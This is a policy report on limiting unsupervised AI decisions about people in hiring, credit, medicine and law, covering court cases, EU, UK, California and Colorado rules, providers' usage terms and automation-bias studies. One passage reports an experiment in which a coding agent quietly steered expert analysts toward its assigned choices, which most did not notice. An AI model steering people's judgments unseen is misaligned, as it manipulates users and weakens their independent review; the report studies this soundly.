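# Restricting unsupervised AI decisions in hiring, credit, medicine and law until the model's assumptions are tested

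## What an unsupervised decision is, and what a model can assume

A restriction on unsupervised AI decisions is a policy rule that bars an artificial intelligence (AI) system from making high-stakes decisions about people on its own until someone has tested the assumptions built into it. A decision is high-stakes if it gives, denies or materially changes a person's access to work, credit, care or legal rights. Examples include who gets a job or a loan, what treatment a patient receives and how a legal dispute ends. The developer makes the system, and the deployer (an employer, a bank, a hospital or a court) uses it to make these decisions.

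"Unsupervised use" means that an AI output takes effect on a person before anyone who could change it has examined the case. The phrase is unrelated to "unsupervised learning", a way of training models. The alternative is human review, in which a person with the time, information, competence and authority to change the outcome examines the individual case.

### One job application

A lawsuit in California shows how hard it can be to tell from outside which of the two an applicant got. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a finance degree, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, a company whose software employers use to collect and screen applications, and was rejected every time. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised his account in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024). He would find a posting on a site such as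 LinkedIn, follow the link to a Workday page on the employer's website, create an account, and upload his résumé or type in its contents. The résumé said he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, which hinted at his age, race and sex. Many of the jobs also required a Workday-branded assessment or a personality test. On one occasion he applied to the insurer Unum for a customer service job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

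Nobody has yet established what happened in that hour. One Workday tool, Candidate Skills Match, uses AI to extract skills from the job posting and the application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Workday says employers can switch the tool on or off, or ignore its results. The judge reasoned that the speed and number of the rejections supported a plausible inference that software was rejecting Mobley automatically, in a passage quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A commentary in the *Employee Relations Law Journal*, *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), raises another possibility: the employer may have set a "knockout" requirement, such as a minimum qualification, and the software would then have applied the employer's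 rule without exercising any judgment.

Workday denies that its tools make hiring decisions. In November 2026 it asked the court to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers' recruiters choose whom to reject, and that for the overwhelming majority of the group there is no evidence that its AI scored them. The hearing is due on March 9, 2027.

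Whatever the court finds, a person could have stepped in at several points. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) divide a résumé screener into intake of the application, controls on who may change the rules, evaluation, a record of the result, and review or automatic action. Before any application arrives, someone at the employer writes the requirements and switches features on, which affects every case. A recruiter could read the résumé before the software evaluates it, open the file once a "low" result appears, or hold the rejection email until a colleague approves it. A complaint or an audit could also reopen the case, but only after the applicant has received the rejection.

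### The range from advice to decision

Deployers can divide the work between software and people in five main ways. They differ most clearly in what happens if no person acts.

| Arrangement | If no person acts | Does someone examine the case before it takes effect? |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives information | No decision follows | Yes, the person who decides |
| AI recommends, a person decides | No decision follows | Yes, unless the person approves without looking |
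| AI decides, a person can veto | The AI's decision takes effect | Only in the cases that person opens |
| AI decides, a person checks a sample afterwards | The AI's decision takes effect | No |
| AI decides alone | The AI's decision takes effect | No |

The largest change comes between requiring approval and allowing a veto. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare a required approval to a gate, because nothing gets through until a person opens it. They compare a veto to a switch, because the process runs unless someone intervenes. An influential older scale of automation places the two one step apart, at levels 5 and 6, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind at that step. Suppose a lender's software decides 1,000 applications a day and a loan officer has an hour to veto any of them. If the officer opens 20 files, the other 980 decisions are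 unsupervised, even though the officer could have vetoed any one of them.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which sets out autonomy levels for software security, puts the veto and the sample audit in the same level and limits that level to reversible actions with limited consequences. For decisions about people, it helps to separate them, because a veto can stop a decision before it affects an applicant or patient, while an audit comes afterwards. The length of the delay doesn't matter if the review happens before the decision takes effect. If a hospital holds a week's decisions until a reviewer has checked the whole batch, Baum and Laux class the arrangement with live supervision, because a correction can still arrive in time.

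A decision is also unsupervised when the person who approves it has not examined the case. A manager who must click "approve" is a gate in their sense, however routine the click, but they add that the right position is worth little without the capacity, information and authority to use it. Employers can misjudge whether their own decisions are supervised. Most of those in a study by the UK's data protection regulator thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions, when in practice the tools were making them, according to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026).

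One organisation may be at both ends of the range. For example, an employer may require a manager to approve every job offer but let its software send rejections without human review. The employer could then truthfully say that "a person approves every hire", but this would not help rejected applicants, because no person reviewed their cases.

The phrase "human in the loop" obscures these differences. Baum and Laux reserve it for the gate. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses it for nearly the reverse, a system in which AI leads the decision and consults a person only in selected cases. *Humanwashing* (2026) traces the phrase to control engineering, where the loop was a feedback cycle in which sensors measured a machine, a controller adjusted it, and the sensors measured it again. Decision systems usually lack this feedback. An employer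 that rejects an applicant, for example, does not normally learn how the applicant would have done in the job.

### Four kinds of implicit assumption

An implicit assumption is something a system treats as true or relevant although nobody stated or approved it. An employer's demand for three years' experience is explicit, because someone chose it and can defend it or drop it, even if it is foolish. Four kinds of implicit assumption matter for the restriction: those about what the system predicts, which traits it counts, how the deployer puts the question, and whether the cases in testing resemble the cases in use.

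The target is the quantity that decision-makers need to know, and often nobody can record it. Developers then use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of hiring, where success in a job is subjective and hard to measure, so evaluations often use past hiring decisions instead. A model can match those decisions almost perfectly and still predict job performance poorly. Past decisions also affect the outcomes in the data. As *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) recounts, Coston and colleagues showed that risk under the decisions people actually made can differ from risk under some other decision. A hypothetical hospital that wants to find the patients who most need a nurse's visit might train a model to predict days spent in hospital. A man who lives three hours away and stays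 at home when he is ill would have few hospital days, so the model would rank him among the healthy.

A system also has to weigh the facts about a person, and it may weigh some of them in ways the deployer doesn't expect. For example, a model might give a lower score to a loan applicant who lives in a mobile-home park than to another applicant with the same income, debts and payment record, even though nobody at the lender decided that a mobile home should count against a borrower. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes an early method for finding this kind of assumption in language models. The researchers used a language model to generate decision scenarios, such as whether to grant a work visa, and had people check them. They then changed only the person's age, race or gender and compared the answers.

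The wording and format of a question can change a model's decision. Suppose an online tribunal asks a model whether to dismiss a tenant's claim, and the model answers yes. A clerk then asks, about the same file, whether the claim should go ahead, and the model answers yes again. The tribunal had assumed that the wording made no difference. Roy and colleagues measured something similar in hiring. When they removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, one model, MiniMax-M3, lowered its average score from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100. When they asked the same model to shortlist or reject, it shortlisted both versions every time. The order of résumés also mattered. When the stronger of two résumés came first, two of the four models picked it less than half the time.

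Correct test results can mislead when a model is used on people unlike those it was tested on. A retailer might test a screener on applicants for office jobs, find it accurate and then use it for warehouse jobs. Warehouse applicants type a few lines on a phone, and the screener treats a short résumé as a sign of little experience. Readers of published studies can make the same mistake. Roy and colleagues used a language model to generate their baseline résumés for 14 jobs in the Indian labour market. An employer in Ohio that relied on their figures would be assuming that its own applicants have similar résumés.

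### Scoring models and language models

These assumptions enter by different routes depending on how the system works. A statistical scoring model starts from a table of past cases. Each row is a person, each column is a feature such as income or missed payments, and one further column, the label, records how the case turned out. A fitting procedure chooses a weight for each feature so that the weighted totals predict the labels as closely as possible. A very simple credit model might come out as:

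score = 600 + 5 × (years in current job) − 40 × (missed payments)

An applicant with four years in the job and two missed payments scores 540. If the lender's cutoff is 560, the application fails.

People build assumptions into such a model when they choose its label and features. For example, they might use "repaid within two years" to stand for creditworthiness, and include missed loan payments but not rent payments. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of how data scientists construct the variable a model predicts, found that many of their prediction tasks are measurement problems. It discusses Mussgnug's argument that data scientists who recast measurement as prediction end up predicting one existing measurement of a concept instead of trying to measure the concept itself.

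A large language model (LLM) doesn't need such a table. Its developer first trains it to predict the next word across a vast body of text, which is called pretraining, and then to follow instructions. A deployer who wants it to judge applications writes a prompt containing the job requirements, the résumé and the answer format. Usually nobody fits the model to that employer's past hires or lists the features it may use. Every word in the prompt can affect the answer, including the name at the top of the résumé.

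Some of an LLM's assumptions therefore come from pretraining, where the text may link certain kinds of people with certain kinds of work. Others come from the developer's later training and the deployer's prompt, and the prompt alone can change results substantially. In Anthropic's 2023 tests, adding a statement that discrimination is illegal nearly eliminated the differences between groups, without any change to the underlying model. Models also differ in what their scores mean. Roy and colleagues found that the cutoff at which a model's scores best matched its own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73, depending on the model. A score of 65 would therefore suggest shortlisting by one model and rejection by another.

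Testing the model alone can therefore miss important problems, so tests should cover the configured system, which includes the model and its prompts, rules, output format, permissions and workflow. The two routes can also be combined, since an LLM can write the analysis behind a scoring model. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* examines whether such analyses estimate the outcome needed for the decision.

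### The rule in three parts

The restriction is a conditional rule, with a scope, a set of tests and a condition for release:

1. A deployer may not put a configured system to unsupervised use for high-stakes decisions in hiring, credit, medicine or law.
2. The prohibition holds until someone has tested that configured system, for that decision, for all four kinds of implicit assumption.
3. If the results meet a standard set in advance, the deployer may reduce human review in steps, each allowed only after results from the step before. This is staged release.

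Until the model's assumptions are tested, the software may still provide information and recommendations, as long as a person examines each case. Changing the model or rewriting the prompt creates a differently configured system, and earlier test results may not apply to it.

A permanent ban, unlike a restriction that lasts until a model is tested, has no condition for lifting it. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), which collects practitioners' views on human oversight, includes both approaches. One practitioner, speaking of the energy industry, wanted to keep people in the loop at the start and then "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. Another described defence surveillance, where national law makes a human responsible for lethal autonomous decisions regardless of test results. In 2023, Anthropic did not permit the use of its models for high-risk automated decisions,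 and it also gave no condition for lifting the restriction.

A duty to explain begins after a decision and concerns one person's case, while the conditional rule applies before the first unsupervised decision and concerns how the system behaves across many cases. A duty to explain lets the system go on deciding in the meantime, so a lender could tell every refused applicant which factors lowered the score without anyone having checked whether the score predicts the right thing. A lender that had met its condition could still owe each refused applicant an explanation.

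## How laws and providers' terms define a decision made without a person

Suppose a recruiter sees that the employer's software has scored a job application 41 out of 100, and rejects the applicant. This is unsupervised use if the recruiter looks only at the score and moves on after ten seconds. If the recruiter also reads the résumé and a work sample, and could invite the applicant to an interview but decides against it, the process is human review.

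Laws differ on which decisions count as automated. In the EU, the UK and California, privacy law defines them mainly by how much a person contributed to the decision. Colorado's law looks mainly at how much the software contributed, so an employer can have duties to an applicant even when a person reviews the application carefully. Many of these duties begin only after a rejection, when the applicant may get an explanation or have the decision reconsidered.

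### The European Union: when a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's introductory text gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

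The EU's Court of Justice treats Article 22 of the GDPR as a general prohibition, which protects people whether or not they invoke it. An organisation may still automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. None of the three exceptions depends on test results, so Article 22 alone would not stop a lender with a customer's valid consent from automating its decisions with a model that nobody had checked for implicit assumptions.

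In its SCHUFA judgment of December 7, 2023, the Court made it harder for employers to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by putting a recruiter at the end of an automated process. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving a negative score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method, treated the details as a trade secret and argued that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

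The judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not get a proper explanation from anyone, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, would not have made a decision.

Hiring software often comes from a separate company too, as in Derek Mobley's case against Workday. The SCHUFA judgment concerned credit, but the same reasoning could apply to a vendor whose scores recruiters follow almost automatically. If the employer runs the software itself, the question is whether the recruiter had a real part in the decision. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, so only the careful rejection meets the standard,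 not the quick one.

The Court did not say how closely a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. An employer could count how often its recruiters depart from the software's recommendations, but the count is hard to interpret. If recruiters reject 199 of 200 low-scoring applicants, they may have followed the scores without reading the applications, or they may have read all 200 and found 199 too weak. To tell which, the employer would also need to know which applications the recruiters opened and how long they spent on each.

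### The AI Act: oversight without approval of each case

The EU's AI Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The Act exempts some listed systems that only do preparatory work, but never those that profile people, which includes software that scores applicants. The recruiter's software is therefore high-risk in both versions of the case.

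The developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The Act also requires the developer to help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite other evidence that should make them doubt it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

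These duties do not generally require a person to approve each decision. The Act does require two people to confirm a match from certain remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it, but it has no equivalent rule for hiring or credit. An employer might therefore argue that a trained supervisor who can halt the screener satisfies the oversight duty, even if nobody reads the rejections before they go out. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to those rejections, so the employer would also need to qualify for one of that article's exceptions.

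None of the high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to two dates:

- **December 2, 2027** for the uses that the Act lists by purpose. These include hiring, credit scoring of individuals, emergency triage of patients, and systems that help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case.
- **August 2, 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, including medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale.

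Both dates could thus apply in a hospital, one to the system that ranks emergency patients and the other to the system that reads their scans. Until the first date, Article 22 remains the main EU rule for the recruiter's decision.

### The United Kingdom: automation with safeguards

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it with provisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 that took effect in February 2026. Under those provisions, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which includes scoring a person from their data. A minister can make regulations that decide whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case.

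The test resembles the European one, and the quick rejection would probably fail both, but the consequences differ. An employer in Britain no longer needs a contract, a law or the applicant's consent to automate most significant decisions. It must instead tell applicants about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The old prohibition still largely applies to decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

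British law therefore permits the quick rejection if the employer provides these safeguards, though applicants have to ask for all of them except the information. Employers who mistake an automated decision for mere support, as most did in the recruitment study by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, don't recognise that they owe these safeguards, so they have no reason to set up a way to contest rejections. The regulator consulted on draft guidance about the new rules in 2026, but the test is in the statute and already applies.

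### California: software that replaces the person

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions apply from January 1, 2027. They cover significant decisions in finance, housing, education, employment and health care, but only if the technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that software does this when a business uses its output to make the decision without human involvement. Human involvement has three parts. The reviewer must:

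1. know how to interpret and use the output;
2. review and analyse the output and any other relevant information; and
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The recruiter must meet all three. A recruiter with full authority who looks only at the score fails the second, and one who reads everything but cannot overrule the software fails the third. In the careful version the recruiter meets all three, so the regulations do not apply and give the applicant no right to a notice, an explanation or an appeal, even if the score was the deciding factor.

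The rules also don't cover many smaller employers. They apply only to a business that has annual revenue of roughly $28 million or more, processes the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information.

In brief, a large employer must tell applicants beforehand how the technology works, what role a person has and what their rights are. Afterwards, applicants can ask how the software processed their information and how the employer used the output. The employer must also let applicants either opt out and use another process, or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

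This last duty has an important exception for hiring. According to Zweifel-Keegan, an employer need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the technology solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, and the technology works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The exception therefore depends partly on whether the software measures ability, and an employer whose screener only imitates past recruiters' choices would have little evidence that it does. This comes close to the rule that deployers should test first and automate afterwards, but the exception removes only the opt-out and the appeal, and employers must still inform applicants.

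A separate California law on workplace software, SB 947, covers discipline and firing but not hiring. The governor signed it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027.

### Colorado: a score that the recruiter has seen

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* can apply even to a careful recruiter's decisions. It covers decisions made from January 1, 2027 and replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. It applies to technology that "materially influences" a decision about someone's access to education, work, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. The law does not cover software that only summarises a résumé for a person to read, unless it also produces a score or another inference that influences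 the result.

The law covers hiring and lending but does not list legal disputes. It exempts Colorado health-care providers that are subject to the federal health privacy law from most of its duties, except when they make decisions about jobs. Medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees are also exempt from most of the duties.

CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, objected to the low threshold in its comments on the planned rules. It contrasted the threshold with California's and asked for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law if a person keeps full authority over the decision. The attorney general adopted nearly the opposite presumption on November 19, 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text. The state presumes that a software-generated score, rank, classification or recommendation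 about a person materially influenced the result if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision.

The rules illustrate this with a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score. The employer can probably rebut it, but only with evidence of the manager's own review. If the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list, there is nothing to rebut it with. Staney lists what counts as evidence:

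- the person deciding independently reviewed substantial information other than the software's output;
- they had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- they had the authority to conduct their own review;
- they had the relevant expertise; and
- the employer has made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

Only the careful recruiter can meet most of this list, and only if the employer kept records. An employer that rebuts the presumption takes its software out of the law's scope and owes the applicant no notice or second look. Employers therefore have a practical reason to give recruiters enough time and to keep records of their work.

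Overrides are the weakest evidence of a review on the list. A recruiter who never overrides the software might have read every file and agreed with it, and one who rejects one high scorer in every hundred might be doing so only to create a record of overrides. Logs of which files the recruiter opened are better evidence, but they can't show whether the recruiter would have reached the same decision without seeing the score.

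The U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed the presumption in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), urging the state to narrow it to the standard in the statute. The objection has some force, because the statute requires an actual effect on the outcome, and seeing a score does not prove that the score had one. But the Colorado General Assembly expressly allowed the attorney general to adopt presumptions for this definition, and the employer is much better placed than a rejected applicant to know what the recruiter did.

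### Colorado: what a rejected applicant can ask for

If the law covers the software, the employer must give notice before using it. A prominent public notice near the point where people apply is enough. A rejection then starts a series of deadlines, which Staney takes from the adopted rules:

- Within **30 days** of the decision, the employer must send a disclosure explaining what it decided and what part the software played.
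- If the applicant asks for more information, the employer has **15 days** to provide it.
- If the applicant asks for human review, the employer must confirm the request within **10 days** and complete the review within **45 days**.

An applicant who receives the disclosure on the thirtieth day and immediately asks for a review could therefore wait until 75 days after the rejection for an answer, and the employer may well have filled the job by then.

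The disclosure could still reveal an implicit assumption. The August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* gave the example of an applicant rejected because software had made inferences about their socioeconomic status from their employment history and location. Under that draft, the employer would have had to disclose the inference, the data behind it, and any score that was a principal reason for the rejection. A reference to "internal standards" would not have been enough. The applicant could then correct a wrong address, but the statute gives no right to correct a prediction or a score. To challenge the inference, they would have to ask for human review.

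For that review, the statute requires a reviewer who has authority to change the decision, is trained for the task, considers the relevant primary evidence available, and understands the main factors behind the output. The reviewer must not "default to the system output", and under the adopted rules AI "may not assist" in the review. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the August draft added that, where feasible, the reviewer should be independent of the person who made the original decision and not work under them. None of these requirements applied to the quick recruiter's original decision. Colorado thus allows an unsupervised rejection and requires this review only if the applicant asks for it afterwards.

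Even then, the employer owes the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Littler, a law firm that represents employers, suggests that automation may often not be worth its cost if the employer must also run a parallel process for human review, and that such an employer may have a reasonable argument for declining. Read this broadly, the clause would put the weakest duty on the employers that had saved the most by removing people, whose applicants most need a review. The attorney general has limited how broadly it can be read. The August draft contained factors for judging what is commercially reasonable and presumed in favour of review for some adverse outcomes, and the adopted rules specify when a company can decline a request, as PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports.

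The adopted rules also extend further into credit than the August draft. The draft defined financial services by activities such as lending, transferring money and providing bank accounts. The final definition expressly includes loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS. A lender may therefore have to consider software that decides which overdue borrowers can have a new payment plan, as well as software that decides who gets a loan. Notices are easier for lenders than for employers, because a lender that already sends the refusal notice required by federal credit law need not send a second one, as long as the first also meets Colorado's requirements.

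Enforcement is the law's main weakness. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the statute gives applicants no new right to sue. A company normally gets 60 days to fix a violation that the attorney general thinks can be fixed, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. The Colorado General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the work in fiscal year 2026–27, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. Officials have said they will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw complained that this statement does not bind them and leaves businesses uncertain, and asked for at least twelve months to comply after the state publishes the final rules.

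Enforcement of the law has been on hold since Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to challenge the earlier version, as Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. Staney describes the hold as a court order that lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. As of December 3, the adopted rules were not yet final. The law still takes effect on January 1, 2027, but an employer that ignores a request for review in the first weeks of the year faces no immediate penalty under it. Applicants can still bring claims under the state's discrimination laws, and complying with the new law is no defence to those claims.

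### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

An employer that builds its screener on a commercial language model also accepts the provider's terms. These terms are a contract, so they apply wherever the employer is and can be stricter than local law.

The version of OpenAI's usage policies that took effect on October 29, 2025 prohibits customers from automating "high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". The areas include employment, credit, insurance, housing, medical and legal matters, education and essential government services. This list includes all four sectors this report covers, and the policies make no exception for systems that have passed a test. The policies do not define human review, so OpenAI and a customer could disagree about whether a recruiter who looks at the output for ten seconds has reviewed it.

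Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 is more exact about the review and narrower in scope. Its list of high-risk uses includes legal, health-care, insurance, financial, employment and housing matters. When a customer uses the company's models for advice, recommendations or subjective decisions that directly affect people in these areas, a qualified professional must review the content or decision before it becomes final. The customer must also disclose its use of AI. These requirements apply to consumer-facing uses and not to dealings between businesses. It is unclear whether they cover an employer's internal screening tool, because only the recruiter reads the score, but the decision directly affects an applicant. The policy also prohibits some legal uses outright, including decisions about parole and sentencing, so a judge's review would not make those acceptable.

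Both policies bind the customer. If a vendor builds hiring software on a provider's model and sells it to an employer, the provider deals directly with the vendor, and how far the rule binds the employer depends partly on the vendor's contract with the employer. An employer that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers needs no account with either company, so neither policy applies. The applicant is not a party to any of these agreements and generally cannot enforce them.

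Either provider can suspend or close a customer's account, but little is publicly known about whether they have done so over an unreviewed hiring or credit decision. They would have trouble detecting one, because a provider may be able to see that a customer submitted a résumé and received a score, but not whether a recruiter read the résumé before sending the rejection. The terms are therefore better evidence of what the companies consider acceptable than of how employers behave.

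Providers' terms can also affect who falls under Colorado's law. The statute excludes a chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its acceptable use policy prohibits using its output in such decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly prohibit only unreviewed decisions, so their policies may not meet the second condition. A chatbot that an employer configures to score job applicants fails the first condition regardless of the provider's terms.

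### The recruiter's decision under each rule

The table applies each rule to both versions of the case, assuming that the employer is large enough for the rule to cover it.

| Rule | Quick rejection, score only | Careful rejection, full file read | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Prohibited unless a contract, a law or consent allows it | Outside the rule | In force |
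| EU, AI Act | High-risk system; oversight duties apply | Same duties | Hiring, credit and courts from December 2, 2027; medical devices from August 2, 2028 |
| UK, 2025 Act | Allowed with safeguards; stricter for sensitive data | Outside the rule | In force |
| California, privacy regulations | Notice and access; opt-out or appeal unless the hiring exception applies | Outside the rule | Apply from January 1, 2027 |
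| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Notice, disclosure and, if commercially reasonable, human review on request | Same duties unless the employer rebuts the presumption | Takes effect January 1, 2027; enforcement suspended |
| OpenAI, 2025 policies | Prohibited if a glance at the score is not "human review" | Allowed | Contract term; little known about enforcement |
| Anthropic, 2025 policy | Prohibited if the use counts as consumer-facing | Allowed if the recruiter is a qualified professional and the employer discloses the AI | Contract term; little known about enforcement |

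## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

The restriction relies on human review as the safe alternative to unsupervised use. This works only if reviewers change the wrong outputs and leave the correct ones alone. In experiments, people sometimes accept wrong recommendations because of automation bias, and sometimes replace a correct recommendation with a worse decision of their own.

### People screening résumés

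Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to screen job applicants with the help of a simulated AI. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the applicants were qualified, with about equally good work histories, and the fifth was unqualified. Two of the qualified applicants were white, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version of the experiment. The résumés signalled race through names and membership of student and heritage groups.

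Anyone who chose three qualified applicants had to favour one group by two to one, so the researchers measured how often participants favoured the white applicants. For high-status jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner, they estimated these probabilities:

| What the simulated AI recommended | Probability that participants favoured white applicants |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% |
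| Both groups equally | 49% |
| White applicants more often | 75% |
| Only white applicants | 90% |
| Non-white applicants more often | 25% |
| Only non-white applicants | 9% |

When the bias was moderate, participants favoured white applicants about as often as the software did. When the software recommended applicants of only one race, participants resisted a little but still followed its recommendations roughly nine times in ten. Participants with hiring experience did no better than the others.

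The participants were online volunteers paid $8.65, and real recruiters have more to lose from a bad choice. However, *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites earlier research in which experienced recruiters who said they were sceptical of AI could still accept its inconsistent recommendations. No choice among the qualified applicants was wrong, so the experiment measured how far people follow software rather than how many mistakes they miss. Reviewers may see much the same thing when the bias is real, because everyone on a biased shortlist may be qualified.

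### Experts working with an AI agent

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which expertise did not protect analysts from error. Fifty specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates causes from coincidences, used the company's coding agent to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to recommend whether to extend an advisory programme to all its farms or end it.

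In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), analysts made four choices in which either option was defensible, such as whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

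The figure for the outcome measure was 92%, according to *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* This matters for the restriction because the outcome measure is where a proxy can replace the target. An expert who builds or checks a scoring model with an agent's help could adopt the agent's assumption about what to predict without recognising it as one.

The analysts' own accounts would not have revealed this. When they justified their choices, about 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

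The agent had a smaller direct effect on that final recommendation. Its assigned preference for the recommendation shifted what analysts recommended by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Its preferences on the earlier choices may have mattered more, because in an exploratory analysis the assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

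The researchers had told the agent to take a side, and an ordinary agent might not do so as firmly. But KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that without that instruction, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If many organisations used the same agent, their experts could all lean towards the same choices and mistake this for independent agreement.

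The agent also seems to have been useful. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). All 50 analysts in the trial had an agent, so we can't tell from the random assignment whether it caused this difference. But if it did, the analysts had good reason to trust the agent's code, and may have extended that trust to choices where it had no special authority.

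### Clinicians given wrong advice

Studies in medicine can test error-catching more directly, because the researchers know which advice is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results:

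| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The setting was artificial, and a hospital probably wouldn't keep a product that was wrong this often. Rarer errors might be easier to spot because they stand out, or harder because reviewers have stopped expecting them.

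Training in AI did not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT if they wished, and about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions with clinically significant errors that the researchers had inserted. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

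### How a reviewer comes to agree

This can happen without laziness or bad faith. The recruiter who sees a score of 41 out of 100 then reads the résumé with a low number in mind, and a gap between two jobs starts to look like the reason for it. Psychologists call this anchoring. A first figure pulls later judgments towards it, even if it is arbitrary. In an experiment described by The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, estate agents anchored on manipulated listing prices as heavily as students did. The students admitted being influenced, but the agents mostly insisted that they had relied on their professional judgment. In 77% of decisions in the Anthropic study, the AI agent gave its preference before the analyst had taken a position.

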